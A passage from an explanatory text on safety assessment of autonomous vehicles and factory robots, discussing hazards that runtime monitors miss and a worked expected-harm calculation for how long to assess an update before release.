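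Some hazards lie outside what the monitor checks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that existing safeguards for cars mainly check for collisions and unsafe local manoeuvres, not whether the car can still complete its journey. A car could avoid every obstacle and still run out of power in a tunnel. The hazard list may therefore need a new entry even when the monitor and its fallback worked correctly.

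### The cost of waiting

Every reassessment takes time, and delaying an update that would make the system safer can lead to deaths. Suppose a fleet of vehicles injures 12 people a year and an update is expected to halve that number. If the update works, a four-month assessment results in two injuries that an immediate release would have prevented. If the update instead doubles the injury rate and nobody notices for a year, releasing it immediately causes 12 extra injuries.

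Let p be the chance that the update is bad, and assume that the assessment would catch every bad update. The expected harm from waiting equals the expected harm from releasing immediately when

2 × (1 − p) = 12 × p

This gives a break-even p of one in seven, or about 14%. Above that, the four-month assessment prevents more injuries than it allows. A one-month assessment allows half an extra injury, so it is worthwhile when p is above 4%. Designs that reduce the amount of retesting therefore make it worth checking updates that are less likely to be bad.

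Releasing sooner makes more sense when the operator can detect a bad update quickly. If the operator would notice and withdraw it within a month, it would cause only one extra injury, and the four-month assessment would be worthwhile only if p were above two-thirds. But an operator can't count on noticing a rise in rare fatal accidents that quickly, so those hazards justify a longer assessment.

A reliable safeguard also reduces the harm a bad update can do, so a maker can reasonably release a new planner after brief tests for the hazards the safeguard covers. The maker should use the time saved to assess hazards the safeguard doesn't cover and changes to the brakes, the load or the monitor.

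Reviewing the current system after someone reports a new hazard need not delay any update, so concern about delaying improvements is a poor reason to leave an assessment out of date. The factory can also protect people during the review by halving the vehicle's speed to 1 m/s, which cuts its stopping distance from 2 m to 0.75 m.
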